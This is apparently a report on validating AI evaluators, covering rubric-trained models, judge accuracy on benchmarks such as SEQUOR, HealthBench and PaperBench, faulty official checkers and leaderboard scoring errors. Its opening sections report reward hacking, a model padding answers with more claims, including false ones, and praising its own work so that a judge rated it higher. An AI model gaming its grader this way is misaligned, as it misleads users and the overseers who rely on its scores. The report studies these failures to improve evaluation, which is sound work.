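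In ratings made without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The responses had become almost three times as long and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that require the absence of something, such as errors or invented details. The model could therefore gain credit by adding another paragraph and would rarely lose any. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

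This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train a model on a more balanced rubric. The judges without the rubric were also not entirely neutral, because they were instructed to rate conciseness and count false claims, and newer judges tend to penalise padding. Doctors or patients might have minded the length less, though they would not welcome more errors.

A stronger judge still reduced the loss in quality. According to GPT-5.4, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even with the strong judge, the model trained in science won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

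*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this kind of hacking as overfitting. A rubric is one estimate of what makes a good response, and a model that trains against it for long enough learns the peculiarities of that estimate. Some systems therefore revise their rubrics as the model changes. Shan and Shao warn that this can create a feedback loop in which the rubric and the model both drift away from what people wanted.

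The two criteria that He and colleagues added are a small revision of this sort. Their judge wrongly treated the model's praise of its own work as true, but the original rubrics also had no criterion against such praise. Someone had to notice the behaviour before anyone could write one. The council can list the facts a notice must contain, but not every way it might mislead people. If the council trained a model on its rubric, someone would have to keep reading the notices during training, especially the highest-scoring ones.

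## Reports from benchmarks and organisations that rely on these evaluators

Most teams that use an evaluator test it once on a small labelled sample, then rely on it for thousands of verdicts. Their reports cover topics that experiments often omit, such as constraints from real users, the cost of grading and the work of keeping an evaluator correct. The reports rarely isolate the cause of an error, and they can't include errors that nobody looked for.

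### Answers written to comply or to violate

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep following a user's constraints over 50-turn conversations. They extracted 1,446 constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns", from real conversations and had a judge check every reply.

To choose the judge, they paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, a model wrote one answer when told to follow the constraint and another when told to violate it. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each wrote a full set of answers, and the table shows the average of the two.

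| Judge | Correct on complying answers | Correct on violating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |

The researchers chose GPT-OSS-120B because it was nearly as accurate as GLM-4.7 and more efficient. It wrongly passed 0.7% of the violating answers, whereas good judges missed at least 40% of violations in some tests on ordinary outputs.

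Deliberate violations are probably much easier to spot than accidental ones. A model told to break the rule about pronouns will use them throughout, while a model trying to comply may leave in a single "it". The constraints were also unusually clear. Canaverde and colleagues kept a constraint only if three judges agreed on whether responses met it in at least 70% of the contexts tried. All three judges were among the four in the table.

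The figures for complying answers may be too low. A model that tries to comply sometimes fails, and the researchers checked only some of the answers by hand, so some of GPT-OSS-120B's 11.5% false fails may be correct verdicts. If all of them are errors, and the errors are independent, a perfect reply to three constraints would pass only 69% of the time. But a constant error rate would lower the scores at every turn, so it doesn't explain why accuracy on a single constraint fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last.

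Small changes to correct work make a harder test for evaluators. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one line from a correct program repair, corrupted one output file, or left out an agent's last change to a database. Some of these changes may leave the work correct, so people reviewed every case where the official checker's verdict differed from the intended label. A developer could test an evaluator on the eclipse notice in the same way, by changing "2 August" to "12 August", adding a fourth bullet point or deleting one word.

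Another option is to label ordinary outputs. Purpura and colleagues at the bank Capital One had two experts assess 250 responses that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, had also assessed. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts. The judge marked "Avoid contradictions" as met in at least 99% of responses from every model, which could mean that contradictions were rare or that the judge missed them.

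### Validation against physicians

HealthBench's developers compared their grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) later reanalysed them. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44.

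The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mainly borderline ones. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing the strictest would hardly reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer test cases might reduce disagreement, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

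A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another may still be less reliable than a physician. It could make mistakes on clear cases that no physician would make, and it could favour its own outputs, as graders did in the bias experiments on HealthBench. The validation covered only 34 criteria, which many conversations share. Most of the benchmark's criteria apply to a single conversation, and the grader's error rate on those could differ.

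Other medical benchmarks have adopted the same method. *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses it for Chinese medical questions, and *LiveMedBench* (2026) applied it to 50 cases graded by two physicians. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional's score adjusts for length, which should make it harder to gain points by writing more.

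A rubric that works in one country may be wrong in another. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, medicines and insurance rules. They graded answers from 18 models with the adapted rubrics and with plain machine translations of the originals. The two versions gave different verdicts on 17.7% of the criteria the team had changed, compared with 7.3% when the same grading was repeated. The models' rankings remained similar (rank correlation 0.817), so a stable ranking can hide many wrong verdicts.

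### Validation on attempts to replicate research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The researchers wrote each rubric with an author of the paper it covers, which took tens of hours per rubric. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 separate requirements. OpenAI presents the benchmark as a possible measure of model autonomy for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on risks from advanced models.

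To test possible judges, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The team estimated that an expert would need 12 hours per paper, or $1,200 at $100 an hour. They chose o3-mini, which was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost.

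o3-mini's average hides a weakness. Its F1 was 0.94 on whether the results matched the paper and 0.82 on whether the code had run, but only 0.72 on whether the agent had written the right code. The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 35.4% on requirements about code and less than 2% on each of the other two types. Almost all its credit therefore came from the requirements that the judge found hardest.

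The sample is also small, with only five papers. It includes many verdicts, but one misreading of a paper can affect dozens of them. The team wrote the replications from scratch or adapted the original authors' code, so an agent's mistakes may look different from the ones in these replications.

*Idea2Plan* (2025) used a similar test for model judges of research plans. Two annotators graded 30 plans and agreed on 88.4% of the verdicts, and a third annotator settled the rest. GPT-5 had the highest F1, at 0.937, but every judge gave more false passes than false fails. The benchmark's published results use o4-mini as the judge, so GPT-5's score doesn't apply to them.

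### Errors in official checkers

Programs written by a benchmark's developers often supply the reference labels for testing other evaluators. Audits have found that many of these programs are wrong.

A common fault is checking for something that isn't in the instructions. The developers of Terminal-Bench audited version 2.0 and found problems in 28 tasks, about a third of the benchmark. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the instructions and the checker didn't match in 57% of these tasks. In a task about optimising a database query, the checker rejected any solution that changed the database file, although the instructions didn't forbid this. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same fault and a similar one in a task about a leaderboard. The grader counted only models with results on all 28 of the leaderboard's tests, but the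 prompt didn't mention this condition.

Another 43% of the faulty tasks had stopped working properly because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed, so a checker can become wrong even if nobody edits it.

Correcting such errors can substantially change a benchmark's results. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts attributed 148 of 152 audited cases from three physics benchmarks to errors in the benchmark or grader, and four to the model. After they removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, scores rose by an average of 46 percentage points. On a separate set of expert-written physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some of these gains come from removing questions, so they don't measure grader errors alone.

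Grading errors in both directions can leave the average score almost unchanged. *CodeAssay* (2026), a programming benchmark, had defects in 87 of its first 138 tasks. Regrading stored programs with the repaired tests changed 170 of 1,890 verdicts (9%). Of these, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the pass rate moved by only 0.2 points.

Developers may initially blame the model for a checker's defects. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its checkers, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the problem was first attributed to the model. False passes are probably harder to find, because a passing result gives nobody a reason to investigate.

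Even a rare error can matter if the checker also supplies training rewards. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026), a checking program marked "62°" wrong because the expected answer was "62". Fixing the program changed only 237 of 57,600 verdicts, but some models had already trained on rewards from the faulty version. Regrading their answers corrects the scores but doesn't undo the effects of that training.

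Human review reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. They discarded 68.3% of the tasks overall, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. A year later, an audit found that 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

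Tests of judges contain such errors too. RewardBench 2 uses both programs and manual checks to label the responses in its section on precise instructions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an item that requires the word "aside" in the fifteenth sentence. The response labelled correct has the word in the wrong place and one labelled incorrect has it in the right place, so a judge that counts properly would lose a point.

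### Scoring errors on public leaderboards

Scores can be wrong even when the checker is correct, because it may not run. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. Grading began only when a conversation formally ended, but the general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. HAL had graded only 51% of that agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures.

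When Liu graded the missing conversations with the benchmark's own rule, the general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the two agents tied. Most of the gain came from tasks that required only a lookup, which the rule passes whenever the database stays unchanged. On tasks that required changing the database, the rate rose from 28% to 33%.

HAL's logs had another error that could mislead evaluators. The grader ran the reference solution to find the correct final state of the database, and the software recorded the solution's steps as the agent's own. This affected 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools but appeared to have completed every required action, so an evaluator relying on the log could pass it.

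Liu also regraded old results from a second benchmark, τ²-bench, with newer versions of its evaluator. A correct and publicly announced fix moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Another update failed to recognise the type of agent in four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual steps but still returned a score.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added notes to it, but the old figures remain. Liu could find these errors because both projects publish detailed records. A company that keeps its logs private may have the same problems, but outsiders can't check.

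### Criteria that change after people see outputs

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people revised their criteria while grading outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what they wanted. For example, an official who asked for a "polite tone" may realise only after reading a stiff notice that they also wanted it to sound friendly.

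A specification fixed in advance can therefore record the request accurately but poorly reflect what the person wants. If the council changes its definition of "polite" halfway through a comparison, the earlier and later verdicts no longer measure the same thing, and someone has to regrade the earlier notices.

Even countable constraints can need this kind of revision. In *Logical AI OS* (2026), two auditors reviewed a constraint checker's verdicts and initially disagreed on 27 items. The first auditor changed their mind on eight after reading the second's reasons. For the other 19, the author set general rules, such as not counting punctuation towards length, and the second auditor then agreed with the first on all of them. This agreement shows the rules were clear enough to apply, but another author could have chosen different ones.

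The author then corrected the checker, had the auditors review 86 of the changed verdicts, made one more correction and froze the program. The author left any later problems for the next version so that all results came from the same checker.

Hisada and colleagues included a similar review. After a specialist had settled the criteria for a consultation, two other physicians reviewed them while grading a model's answer. At least one of the two flagged 6.4% of the criteria, often because a criterion combined several requirements or duplicated another. The study doesn't show how many of these problems the physicians would have noticed without grading an answer.

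People who revise criteria after seeing outputs may adjust them to suit a result they like. Qin, Yin and Wang avoided this by hiding the agents' work from the model that wrote their checklists. A developer can get some of the benefit of both approaches by revising the criteria on a pilot set and then testing the evaluator on new outputs.

### Steps for validating an evaluator

These reports support the following procedure:

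1. **Compare every check with the request.** The team behind *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) traced each test to a sentence in the task and flagged those without one. Two flagged tests still reached the final experiment, so someone also has to confirm their removal.
2. **Try outputs with known faults.** The same team wrote 16 faulty programs, and its tests caught 15. The other program wrongly reordered a list that the user had supplied, but the test used a list that was already in order.
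3. **Settle the criteria on pilot outputs.** The developer should then freeze the wording and the evaluator's version, and leave the pilot outputs out of the final test.
4. **Label ordinary outputs from the intended task.** Two people should work independently, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The sample should include outputs that the evaluator passed.
5. **Decide in advance what is good enough.** *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepted its grader if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of three physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval included their average. The second condition is easier to meet with less data, because a small sample gives a wide interval. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a fixed threshold avoids this.
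6. **Keep checking after launch.** Liu recommends publishing the share of outputs that the evaluator actually graded and, after each update, a list of the verdicts that changed.

The number of labels depends mainly on how many violations they include. To estimate a false-pass rate $m$ to within $\pm w$ with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

$$n_v = \frac{1.96^2\, m(1-m)}{w^2}$$

violations. If the council expects its evaluator to miss 30% of violations and wants to know the rate to within 10 percentage points, it needs 81. If the notices violate 15% of their constraints, people have to label about 540 constraints, or 108 notices with five constraints each. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 323 violations and 430 notices.

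Those numbers hold only if errors are independent, and they combine all constraints into one rate. If most of the 81 violations concern length, the council will learn little about how well the evaluator catches wrong dates. The council could add notices with altered dates to get more examples. If the evaluator caught all of 60 such errors, the council could be 95% confident that the evaluator misses fewer than about 5% of errors of that kind.
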